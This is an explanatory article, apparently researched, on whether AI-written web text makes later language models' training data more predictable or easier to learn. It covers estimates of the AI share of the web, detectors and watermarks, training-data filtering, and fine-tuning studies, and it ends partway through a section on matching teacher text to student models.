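# How AI-Written Text on the Web Changes What Later Models Find Easy to Learn

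## What would it mean for AI-written text to make the world easier for AI to learn?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of writing, most of it from the web. Since chatbots came into wide use, language models have produced a growing share of that writing, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones.

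Models may shape the text on the web and, over time, the habits, documents and software that the text describes. All of this may then become easier for later models to learn. This hypothesis, the co-adaptation loop, is hard to test as it stands because it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Learning by prediction

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a model with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During training, a program checks which word followed in the text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its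 weights, so that this word gets a higher probability next time. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is already in it.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next token. The surprise at a token of probability *p* is −ln *p*. If the sentence continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. For these two cases together, the average loss is 1.67 and the perplexity is 5.3, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

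How predictable a text is depends on the model. The same page can have a low perplexity under one model and a high one under another, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare when two models split text into tokens differently.

A model's training corpus is the text it trains on. Every corpus, however large, leaves some questions open, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to answer them in particular ways because of its design and how it learns. Suppose a learner that prefers regular verb forms has seen "walk, walked" and "cook, cooked" many times, then sees a new verb, "to plim", only in the present tense. Nothing in the data rules out "plam", but the learner will produce "plimmed". If it has seen "strove" only once or twice, it may well produce "strived" too. This learner would need very few examples to master a language in which every verb was regular.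 In this sense, a corpus is easy to learn when it matches what the learner would have guessed anyway. In iterated learning, where each learner's output becomes the next learner's data, even a mild preference for "strived" might build up.

Language models have their own learning biases. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although both orders contain the same amount of information by the standard measures.

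Finzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content in a text. Some content is random as far as any learner with limited computing power can tell. A configuration file full of randomly generated passwords and keys is mostly like this, so it is very hard to predict but has almost nothing in it to learn. Other content has structure, such as the inner workings of an algorithm, and a model that picks up the structure may reuse it on quite different tasks. They call the amount of structure that a learner can extract epiplexity. Highly repetitive code has little of either kind of content. Perplexity would therefore fall if repetitive code replaced either random keys or intricate algorithms on the web, but only replacing the algorithms would leave a model with less to learn.

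### The loop, link by link

The loop starts when a model generates text. A program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Drawing from the original probabilities produces too many odd words, so developers often use a setting called temperature to sharpen the probabilities, which favours words the model already rated as likely. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" in the textbook example rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. In this toy case, the original model's perplexity is about 3.4 on words drawn without sharpening and about 2.8 on words drawn with it. This example doesn't show whether a different model would also find such text more predictable.

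People then choose which drafts to publish, and software ranks, tests, moderates or deletes them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates this selection from drift, the accidental loss of rare forms when each generation copies a finite sample of the one before. The effect of selection depends on what people select for, which Riis proves for idealised generators that work from only a few words at a time. If people publish whatever is typical, the public text settles into a state where looking at longer stretches no longer helps prediction. If the rules of publication reward correctness or novelty, some of the longer-range structure survives. Even good selection can remove useful text, because a polished proof or a working program usually reaches the web without the failed attempts behind it, which could have taught a later model how to search or debug.

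Next, people and software respond. Writers accept a model's suggestions or pick up its phrases, and some website owners add plain-text pages meant for AI. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, offer a simple mathematical account of the writers. Each author has a preferred style *r*, everyone uses a model with style *q*, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures the pressure to conform. An author's style settles at

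(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*.

With λ at 0.6 for everybody, the difference between any two authors shrinks to 40% of the difference between their preferred styles. If developers keep retraining the model on what the authors write, the common style *q* moves, but the spread between authors stays the same. In this account, variety falls because everyone shares one model and feels pressure to sound like it, not because of the retraining. The result assumes that preferred styles never change, which seems doubtful for people who grow up reading AI-written text.

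A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, then collects the result. Site owners increasingly ask crawlers to stay away. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web, each with billions of pages. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers then remove duplicates and score documents with quality filters, which often favour text resembling Wikipedia or books. A training corpus therefore contains only part of what was crawled, which is itself only part of the web, so a change on the web may be more or less pronounced in the corpus.

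Finally, the next model trains on the new corpus, and minimising cross-entropy loss pulls it towards that corpus's next-token probabilities, no matter who or what wrote the text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses what happens when every new corpus mixes the latest model's output with text from a stable outside source. The fraction from outside is called the fresh share. If it is 10%, each round of training removes 10% of the remaining gap between the model and the outside source, so about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 rounds. This result is reassuring, but it assumes unlimited data and an outside source that does not change. The co-adaptation hypothesis puts the second assumption in doubt, since people who respond to models will also write differently when they write without one.

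The general study of models that change their own data is called performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020), which gives the example of traffic predictions that influence traffic. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, where the model changes to fit the world, from steering, where the model's predictions change the world.

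### Three claims that can come apart

Discussions of AI-written text often run together three claims:

- The predictability claim: text on the web is becoming more predictable to language models.
- The degradation claim: models that train on this text lose variety or accuracy. Model collapse is the best-known version.
- The rearrangement claim: people, software and institutions are changing in ways that let models handle them better.

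Any of these could be true while the other two are false.

Suppose a security scare led developers to stop posting configuration files that contain random keys. The average loss on web text would fall slightly, so the predictability claim would hold. Models would miss nothing useful, and nobody would have made the change to help them.

Only degradation has been tested in an experiment. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a model that keeps updating its weights while in use. When the current model both wrote the text and learned from it, its predictions of real text got worse, and its output became almost entirely repetitive. When the original, frozen model wrote the text and a separate copy learned from it, the damage was far smaller, even though the copy's weights moved further from their starting point. The harm therefore came mostly from the feedback,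 and much less from the text being machine-written. This was a closed test that involved no changes to web pages or institutions.

People were already rearranging the world to suit machines before chatbots existed. Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, uses the term "enveloping" for building a suitable environment around a machine of limited ability. A dishwasher, for example, works because it is a waterproof box designed around what the machine can do. *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* (Zong and Elavsky, 2026) recounts a 2016 press demonstration in Los Angeles where a semi-autonomous Volvo repeatedly failed to move because its cameras could not detect the faded lane markings. The US federal manual on road signs and markings now has a new part on automated vehicles, according to AASHTO Journal's *New Manual on Uniform Traffic Control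 Devices Issued*. California's transport department has drafted its own version, which lists measures such as broken lines with uniform lengths and gaps, and contrast markings on pale road surfaces (Caltrans, *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)*, 2024). Repainting roads in this way does not add AI-written text to the web or make language models worse.

### What would count for and against each claim

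| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | One fixed model has a lower loss on web text from later years, for the same topics and kinds of page | The loss stays level or rises, or the fall disappears once topics and kinds of page match |
| Degradation | Two models differ only in how much AI-written text they trained on, and the one with more has less varied output or makes more errors | The two models do equally well at the fresh shares found in real corpora |
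| Rearrangement | People alter a document, program or road for the sake of models, and models then handle it better | The change came before the models, would have happened anyway for human users, or brings models no gain |

The predictability test needs a fixed model because newer models predict nearly everything better, including old books. But a fixed model wasn't trained on the names and events of later years. These raise its loss on newer text and could hide a real increase in predictability.

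Average loss can fail to show degradation. If a word makes up one token in a million and the loss on it doubles from 14 to 28, the average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.000014. A model could lose much of the tail (the rare words, constructions, facts and styles) while its overall score hardly changed, so a good test has to measure performance on rare things directly. If the AI-written text replaced human text in the corpus rather than being added to it, the harm may simply come from having less human text.

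The claim that people are rearranging the world to suit machines is hard to judge because their motives can be mixed. Zong and Elavsky attribute the push for better road markings largely to the self-driving car industry, but they also note that clearer lines help every driver, particularly at night, and were always needed. Some changes made for today's models may also be temporary. Floridi describes enveloping as a trade-off in which more capable machines need less of it, so people will have less reason to rearrange the world if models become good enough at handling it as it is.

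Good evidence for all three claims would still not establish a loop, because each could have a separate cause. The most direct test is to break one link and see whether the effect weakens, as the test-time training experiment did by freezing the writer. Researchers can't freeze every model that writes for the web, so there they have to rely on comparisons over time, or between places and groups that adopted AI early and late.

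## How much of the web is written by AI, and how much of that reaches training sets?

Published estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from a tenth to three quarters. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count, and some from the software they use to detect AI text.

### The Pew study and its detector

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center in the US drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. They ran each page through Open Pangram, a free AI detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Detectors of this design give higher scores to text that AI has edited more heavily, according to *EditLens* (2025). The Pew team counted every page that scored 0.2 or more.

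In July 2026 this came to 10% of pages. But many pages on the web are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Among pages dated after that, the share was 35%, the same as Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites in the Internet Archive. The figure for dated pages is less certain because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the sample is at most 1,500 pages. Blog posts and news stories usually have dates, so they are probably overrepresented in it.

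Commercial sites have the highest share of AI text. In early 2026 the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages, 4.59% of .org pages, 1.03% of .edu pages and 0.76% of .gov pages. The .gov figure amounts to about five pages out of 669, too few to rank .gov reliably below .edu.

The early snapshots show how often the detector mislabels human writing as AI. In the first half of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, it flagged 1.09% of .com pages and 0.41% of .gov pages. Nearly all of these must be false positives. Pangram's paid model found very little AI text in the same period. A false-positive rate of 1% hardly matters for .com pages now, but it could account for much of what the detector flagged on university and government sites.

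Misses push the count the other way. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *p* of human pages and catches a share *s* of AI pages, the true AI share is

(*f* − *p*) / (*s* − *p*).

With *f* at 10%, *p* at 1% and *s* at 72%, the true share would be 12.7%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the 72% in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by testing Open Pangram on a standard collection of AI texts. They also applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages, letting the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text, and 32.8% of English pages did.

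That is three times Pew's figure for English, from the same archive and the same detector, one month later. Part of the difference may come from the pages that Visokay and colleagues left out. They excluded captures with no usable text and pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which together make up 42% of what the crawler collects. If Pew's sample included such pages and the detector flagged none of them, 32.8% of the pages they kept would be about 19% of all pages, and a detector that catches 72% of AI text would flag about 14%. A different threshold could explain the rest. At the setting that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. This rough calculation suggests that the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures.

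The corrected estimate relies heavily on one detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also ran Binoculars on the English pages, but according to their fitted model, it did barely better than guessing. In other languages, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI texts in a test with output from 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the tests covered. Their 17% figure for non-English pages is therefore much less certain than their English figure.

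In both studies, .com has the most AI text and .edu and .gov the least. Visokay and colleagues also looked at how many links point to each site. Sites with few incoming links, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, produced nearly four-fifths of the increase in AI text since 2021. Among the few hundred most-linked domains, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, the AI share was 11.6%.

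Word and punctuation counts provide a check that doesn't require a detector. Among dated pages in the Pew sample, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. The combined frequency of a list of words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", doubled within the first year and then stopped rising, even though the share of flagged pages kept growing. Such lists seem to go out of date quickly.

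### Why other counts are higher

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. It averages the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and listicles with publication dates, and counts an article as AI-written if AI wrote or helped to write most of it. By that standard, 35.9% of new articles were AI-written a year after ChatGPT's launch, and 48% after two years. The share has stayed at about half since then, and was 49.9% in early 2026. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT.

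*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025), a study by the search-analysis software company Ahrefs, reports that 74.2% of new English pages in April 2025 contained some AI text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Between 28% and 39% of pages had more than 40% AI text, depending on how one reads the breakdown, a range that includes Pew's 35%. Ahrefs took one page per domain, which gives small, little-known sites a lot of weight. It used its own detector without giving error rates, and began offering that detector to customers shortly afterward. Ahrefs sells services to businesses that want to rank well in search, so the study is also marketing.

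*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites by scoring 15 pages from each, which cancels out many of the errors on single pages. In tests, it wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. Of the sites archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The paper describes the 2026 figure as a lower bound because its detector misses text from the newest models.

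| Study | What the researchers looked at | What they counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Substantial signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, with dates after ChatGPT's launch | Substantial signs of AI writing or editing | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages in all languages, August 2026 | AI-written or AI-edited, corrected for detector error | 24% |
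| He and Govindan | English-language sites, January to July 2026 | Mostly AI-written | 20.9% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-written or AI-assisted | 49.9% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74.2% |

As new pages replace old ones, the AI share of the whole web climbs towards the AI share of new pages, so it can keep rising despite the plateau Graphite found in new articles. But Visokay and colleagues found that the rise has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since then. A steady AI share of new articles wouldn't explain this unless new pages were also replacing old ones faster. Perhaps the AI share of company sites, product pages and other pages that Graphite leaves out is rising towards that of articles.

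All of these figures except Ahrefs' come from Common Crawl, which misses most social media and anything behind a login. Some paywalled sites also block its crawler, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* points out, and humans presumably wrote most of their content. The AI share of everything people read may therefore be lower, but the share in the crawl is the one that matters for training.

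### From the crawl to the corpus

Most crawled pages never reach a training set. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes how developers made seven large open corpora from Common Crawl. Software first extracts the text from each page's code, and simple rules remove stray code, very short pages and pages in the wrong language. Developers then remove duplicates and filter for quality, often with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise good text.

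He and Govindan's study gives an idea of how many pages filtering removes, because they used the quality rules of Dolma, an open training corpus, to find pages with enough prose for their detector. Of the 50 million recent pages they started with, all labelled as English by Common Crawl, only 32% had at least 200 tokens of English text. Applying Dolma's rules left 27%, and removing pages that mostly repeated others on the same site left 21%.

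Deduplication may be less effective against AI text than it was against older spam, because a spammer who used to post the same article on a thousand sites can now have a model write a different version for each one.

Developers then set the mixture weights, which determine how much of the corpus comes from web pages and how much from books, code or scientific papers. Suppose that a share *a* of crawled pages is AI-written, and that the filters keep AI pages *k* times as often as human ones. If the pages are equally long, the AI share after filtering is

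*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*).

If *a* is 24%, filters that keep AI pages twice as often as human pages would raise the AI share of the filtered pages to 39%, and filters that keep them half as often would lower it to 14%. If filtered web pages make up 60% of the corpus and humans wrote the rest, the fresh share is 77% in the first case and 92% in the second. Filtering can therefore matter as much as the amount of AI text on the web.

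### Do quality filters remove AI text or prefer it?

The classifiers used to filter three training corpora should favor pages that read like a chatbot's answer, because each learned partly from text or quality scores that models produced. *Gaperon* (2025) explains that the classifier behind DCLM, a popular open corpus, learned what good text looks like from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written by models. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu learned from quality scores that Meta's model Llama 3 gave to web pages, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). For a third corpus, *GneissWeb* (2025) used the DCLM classifier together with a new one trained partly on synthetic data.

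Pipelines like DCLM's also accept or reject whole documents. *FLUX* (2026) criticises this practice for discarding good passages on messy pages. Human discussions are often messy, while AI text tends to be tidy throughout, so the practice may favour AI text further.

The few measurements are less clear. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and had models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through steps that developers use for training data, including a perplexity filter and a filter that removes passages with similar meanings. The human comments survived best, together with AI comments deliberately varied by using many models and assigning each a topic or tone. The filters removed more of the comments from a single model. In this test, the filters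 removed text for being too similar and did not favour AI text as such. The quality classifier scored most of the AI documents in the middle range, while scores for the human documents were more spread out.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests whether nonsense pages and poisoned text get through the pipelines that filter web text for training. Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages, which a simple program strings together from common word sequences. When the researchers rebuilt the pipeline of the open corpus FineWeb, 3% of the archived maze pages got through. They then searched more than 443 million documents from the real FineWeb and found one such page, which FineWeb's language filter had rated as English with 98.5% confidence. Text from published poisoning attacks, which is meant to corrupt a model, passed the rebuilt pipelines nearly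 as often as clean versions of the same text.

Neither study settles how much AI-written text reaches training sets, because YouTube comments and deliberate nonsense are both unlike ordinary AI-written articles. A better test would run human and AI-written pages on the same topics through every step of several pipelines. Comparing models trained on older and newer crawls would show whether the AI-written text did harm, but not how much of it got in. The largest AI companies also keep their filters secret, so results for open corpora may not apply to their training sets.

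### Telling human text apart

Developers who want to keep AI text out could run a detector over the whole crawl, but the results would depend heavily on which one they chose. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that open-source detectors mislabelled up to 78% of human text, while Pangram's commercial detector made almost no errors. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. Two flagged none of 495 human passages, and the third flagged 4%. All three caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt. But when a model was shown five passages by one author and asked to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing.

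Scientific text is also growing fast. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv have doubled, and its operators introduced a cap in October 2026. They also ban researchers who submit AI text without checking it, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The increase is only indirect evidence of AI writing, since researchers may also be using AI to work faster and then writing the papers themselves.

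Detectors also fall behind as new models come out. In September 2026 the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool. When He and Govindan made 67 sites with the new version, their method, which had worked well on older Wix sites, missed all of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector caught all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for He and Govindan's open method. Pangram has also had to catch up with new models. When it released version 3.3, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human.

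Detectors also flag human writing by mistake. At the threshold that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022. A developer who filtered at that threshold would discard more than a quarter of the human writing on such pages, including some from the tail of the distribution.

A watermark avoids the guesswork by adding a signal to the text as the model writes. In a simple version, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at every step, and the program slightly raises the probability of tokens in one half. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the tokens from the favoured half. In 200 tokens of human text, there will be about 100. A count of 130 is very unlikely to be chance, since fewer than one human text in 10,000 would score that high. Google has put its own watermark, SynthID, into text from its Gemini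 chatbot.

Watermarks only help identify text from models whose makers use them and share a way to check for them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave the watermark out. Paraphrasing or translating a text can remove it, and there is little room for one where only one next token makes sense, as in much computer code. Provenance marks, which are signed records of where a file came from, are even easier to lose. They can stay attached to an image file, but copying a paragraph into a web page doesn't copy the record.

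Some laws now require companies to mark AI-generated content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic text from August 2026, with a grace period for systems already on the market and an exemption for tools that only help with standard editing. China has required both visible labels and hidden labels in file metadata since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. None of these laws can stop a user from pasting unmarked text into a website, and none addresses the AI text already online.

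Developers can look for text that was certainly written by people instead of filtering new text. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to a June 2025 US copyright ruling. Books printed before 2022 contain no chatbot text, though newer ones may. The supply is also limited, scanning costs money, and books contain little of the casual conversation, code and practical detail found on the web.

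Old web archives offer a relatively easy way to avoid text from recent models. If Common Crawl captured a page in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT cannot have written it. The capture date is the one to rely on, because pages can carry false dates and old addresses can get new owners. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997, but He and Govindan later found it hosting machine-written posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Old captures still contain some output from earlier language models, and much of the web in less widely spoken languages was already machine-translated.

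Hardt's reassuring result about retraining assumed an outside source of text that doesn't change, and a dated archive is about as close to that as developers can get. But such an archive contains nothing about events, software or slang from after 2022. To teach a model about those, developers need text from the recent web, where human and AI writing are hardest to separate.

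## Is text written by a model easier for another model to learn?

Models usually find AI-written text easier to predict than human text. That does not show that they learn more from it, because the loss can fall without a model getting any better. The average loss on a text is the sum of two quantities:

loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The entropy is the surprise that would remain even if a reader knew the true probability of every next token. The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities. It is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other. Training reduces only the divergence, because the entropy depends only on the text.

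Suppose a model's loss on web pages is 3.0 nats (units of surprise based on natural logarithms), of which 2.4 is entropy and 0.6 is divergence. If AI-written pages lower the entropy by 0.5 and the divergence stays the same, the model's loss falls to 2.5 and its perplexity falls from about 20 to about 12, even though the model has not improved.

The loss can even fall while the fit gets worse. In the textbook example, suppose people continue "So long and thanks for" with exactly the probabilities that the model gives: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The entropy is 1.21 nats and the divergence is zero. If a program writes the text instead, and it drops "that" and rescales the other three probabilities, the entropy falls to 1.02. The original model still gives "that" a probability of 0.08, so the divergence rises to 0.08, but the total loss falls from 1.21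 to 1.10.

### Why model output has lower entropy

Cutting off unlikely tokens like this is common. In top-p sampling, a program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. This removes part of the tail, whereas a low temperature only makes rare words rarer.

Preference training narrows the style further. People compare a chatbot's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to read ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The volunteers reported that ChatGPT tended to define the main concept, explain the details step by step and finish with a summary, while people wandered off topic, joked and used slang. Guo and colleagues believe preference training explains much of ChatGPT's style, but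 they had no version of the model without it for comparison.

"How Close Is ChatGPT to Human Experts?" (2023) reports one of the first measurements of how predictable chatbot text is. It used a small version of GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of about 27,000 ChatGPT answers and 58,500 human answers to 24,000 English questions. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexities, bunched closely together, while the human answers had a long tail of high values. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before ChatGPT, so it can't have picked up the style from ChatGPT's output.

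ChatGPT's answers also drew on a smaller total vocabulary than the human answers, even though they were longer on average (198 words against 143). On questions taken from Wikipedia, where the answers were of similar length, ChatGPT used 39% fewer different words. But most of the human answers came from a Reddit forum, so some of the overall gap is probably due to the difference between casual and formal writing, and edited human prose might be closer to ChatGPT's.

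### Easy to read and easy to learn

*Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Approaches to Text Readability* (2019) found that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is a poor guide to how easily people can read it. When a model had trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the link between perplexity and readability disappeared or even reversed, because the model had learned to handle complicated sentences.

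TinyStories is a collection of model-written stories that use only words a young child would know. Models far too small to handle web text can learn to write coherent stories from it, and many researchers attribute this to the childlike language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested this explanation by having Meta's Llama 3.1 write two sets of stories from nearly the same template. One set used a child's vocabulary, and the other used words from the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants.

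They then trained models with between 262,000 and 33 million parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. The adult vocabulary did not prevent these models from learning to write coherently. The largest continued adult stories roughly as coherently as a Llama model about 2,000 times its size. Models trained on the adult stories also became coherent sooner than those trained on the children's stories.

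The same small models did much worse when trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages that is about as hard to read as the adult stories. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured this with a learnability ratio, which divides the coherence of a model's output by the coherence of its training text. The ratio was close to 1 for all the synthetic story collections and clearly lower for web text. It tended to be higher when the training text had lower n-gram diversity, which is the number of different short sequences of tokens in a sample of fixed size. By this measure, the synthetic stories were much more repetitive than the web pages, whatever their vocabulary.

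This rules out childlike vocabulary as the explanation but doesn't show that low n-gram diversity is the cause. The low-diversity collections in the comparison were all written by a model following a template, while the high-diversity ones all came from the web, where pages also cover more topics and contain more clutter. The coherence scores came from a Llama model, which may have given higher scores to text from its own model family.

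Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. They took 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and had a Llama model rewrite each paragraph in simpler words and shorter sentences, much as some developers rephrase web text on a larger scale. They then trained models of 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text. Rewriting lowered the entropy of the word frequencies from 10.58 to 9.87 bits. This fall of 0.49 nats is almost the same as in the example above, although word-frequency entropy, unlike the loss, doesn't take context into account.

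As models got smaller, their perplexity rose less on the simplified text than on the original. Velasco and Roque conclude that small models cope better with simple text, but they measured the rise in points of perplexity, which would probably differ between the two versions even if shrinking a model hurt it equally on both. Suppose that shrinking a model adds 0.4 nats of divergence on each version. If the larger model's perplexity was 20 on the original text and 12 on the simplified text, the smaller model's will be about 30 and 18, a rise of 10 points on the original and 6 on the simplified text.

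Training on the simplified text prepared models for other tasks about as well as training on the original text. Velasco and Roque fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task, and tested them on seven language-understanding tasks. The 500-million-parameter models averaged 71.2 when first trained on the original text and 70.8 when first trained on the simplified text, compared with 62.5 for a model first trained on neither.

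The models differed when they answered questions without fine-tuning. Training on the simplified text gave slightly better results on one test of grammar, but training on the original gave better results on easy science questions. On those questions, the largest models scored 41% with the original text and 34% with the simplified text. Some facts were probably lost in the rewriting. The simplified corpus was about 15% shorter, and in one example the Llama model left out that the writer had been sitting in an office. Yam and Paek (2024), in *What Should Baby Models Read?*, also found a benefit from variety. With only 10 million words of training text, their smallest models did better on a mixture of books, speech to children and synthetic stories.

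### Do models learn more from model-written answers?

The strongest evidence that models learn more easily from model-written text comes from fine-tuning. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, on up to 1,000 questions at a time from collections covering mathematics, programming and common sense. They kept the questions the same but used answers from people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. Mistral solved 43% of the test problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, after training on human answers, and 60% after training on GPT-4's. On harder algebra problems, the scores were 21% and 30%. Llama2 gained less, and in one programming test it did very slightly better with human answers than with Claude's.

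Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to familiarity. Before any fine-tuning, both models gave the GPT-4 and Claude answers a much lower perplexity than the human ones. But model-written answers differ from human answers in other ways that could help a model learn.

Model-written answers may be easier to learn from because they spell out more steps. GPT-4's algebra answers were about twice as long as the human ones. Yet when Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for still more detail, the score of Mistral, the model trained on the answers, fell from 30% to 24%. They also had Mistral answer the questions itself and GPT-4 correct only the mistakes. These corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's own but worked about as well for training, giving Mistral a score of 31% on algebra. Extra steps may help up to a point, but they can't explain the whole advantage.

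The advantage does not seem to come from having fewer errors either. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. With correct human solutions, a Gemma model scored 17% and a Llama model 19%. With solutions written by more capable models, both scored 23%. Even when the model-written solutions ended in a wrong answer, the Gemma model learned more from them than from the correct human ones. Both models seem to have learned surprisingly little from the human solutions, since they had already scored 17% and 19% with only four examples in the prompt.

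Correctness still matters. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the models started near zero. Training on wrong solutions raised their scores to 16–21%, and training on correct ones raised them to 34–38%. Chandra and colleagues point out that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many sound steps, so a model can learn a good deal from it.

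Simpler content is another possible explanation. To rule it out, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then compared versions with the same meaning but different perplexities. Mistral scored 30% on algebra after training on the low-perplexity versions of GPT-4's answers, and 23% after training on the high-perplexity ones. This gap may not be due to familiarity alone. For Claude, all six low-perplexity scores are identical to the scores for its original answers, so the test seems to have compared originals with paraphrases. Any mistakes or awkward wording introduced by paraphrasing would then have lowered the high-perplexity scores.

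A cleaner test starts from human answers and changes only the style. Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite human solutions in its own style and kept the versions that still reached the right answer, which were only 24% of the algebra solutions. Mistral scored 19.6% after training on these and 17.4% after training on the human originals for the same questions, a difference of about 17 test questions out of 752. Chandra and colleagues also got better results from human solutions after a model had paraphrased them. Familiar style therefore seems to help, but by less than the full gap between training on human answers and training on model-written ones.

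### Matching the text to the learner

Models don't learn well from just any model's text, and research shows that the most capable model often isn't the best teacher. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 80,000 programming solutions written by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. Qwen's score on a set of contest problems fell from 18.8% to 8.7%.

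Huang and colleagues then had the two models write each solution together. GPT-OSS wrote the reasoning and the code, and Qwen wrote connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see". The models took turns writing up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cut off any text that belonged to the other model's part. Training on these joint solutions raised Qwen's score to 25.4%, even though GPT-OSS had written more than three-quarters of the tokens.

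*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) offers an explanation based on a "perplexity premium", which is a student model's surprise per token on its teacher's text minus its surprise per token on its own text. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is largest on the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability. Many of these tokens may differ only in phrasing from what the student would write, so training changes how the student writes when it should be improving how it solves problems.

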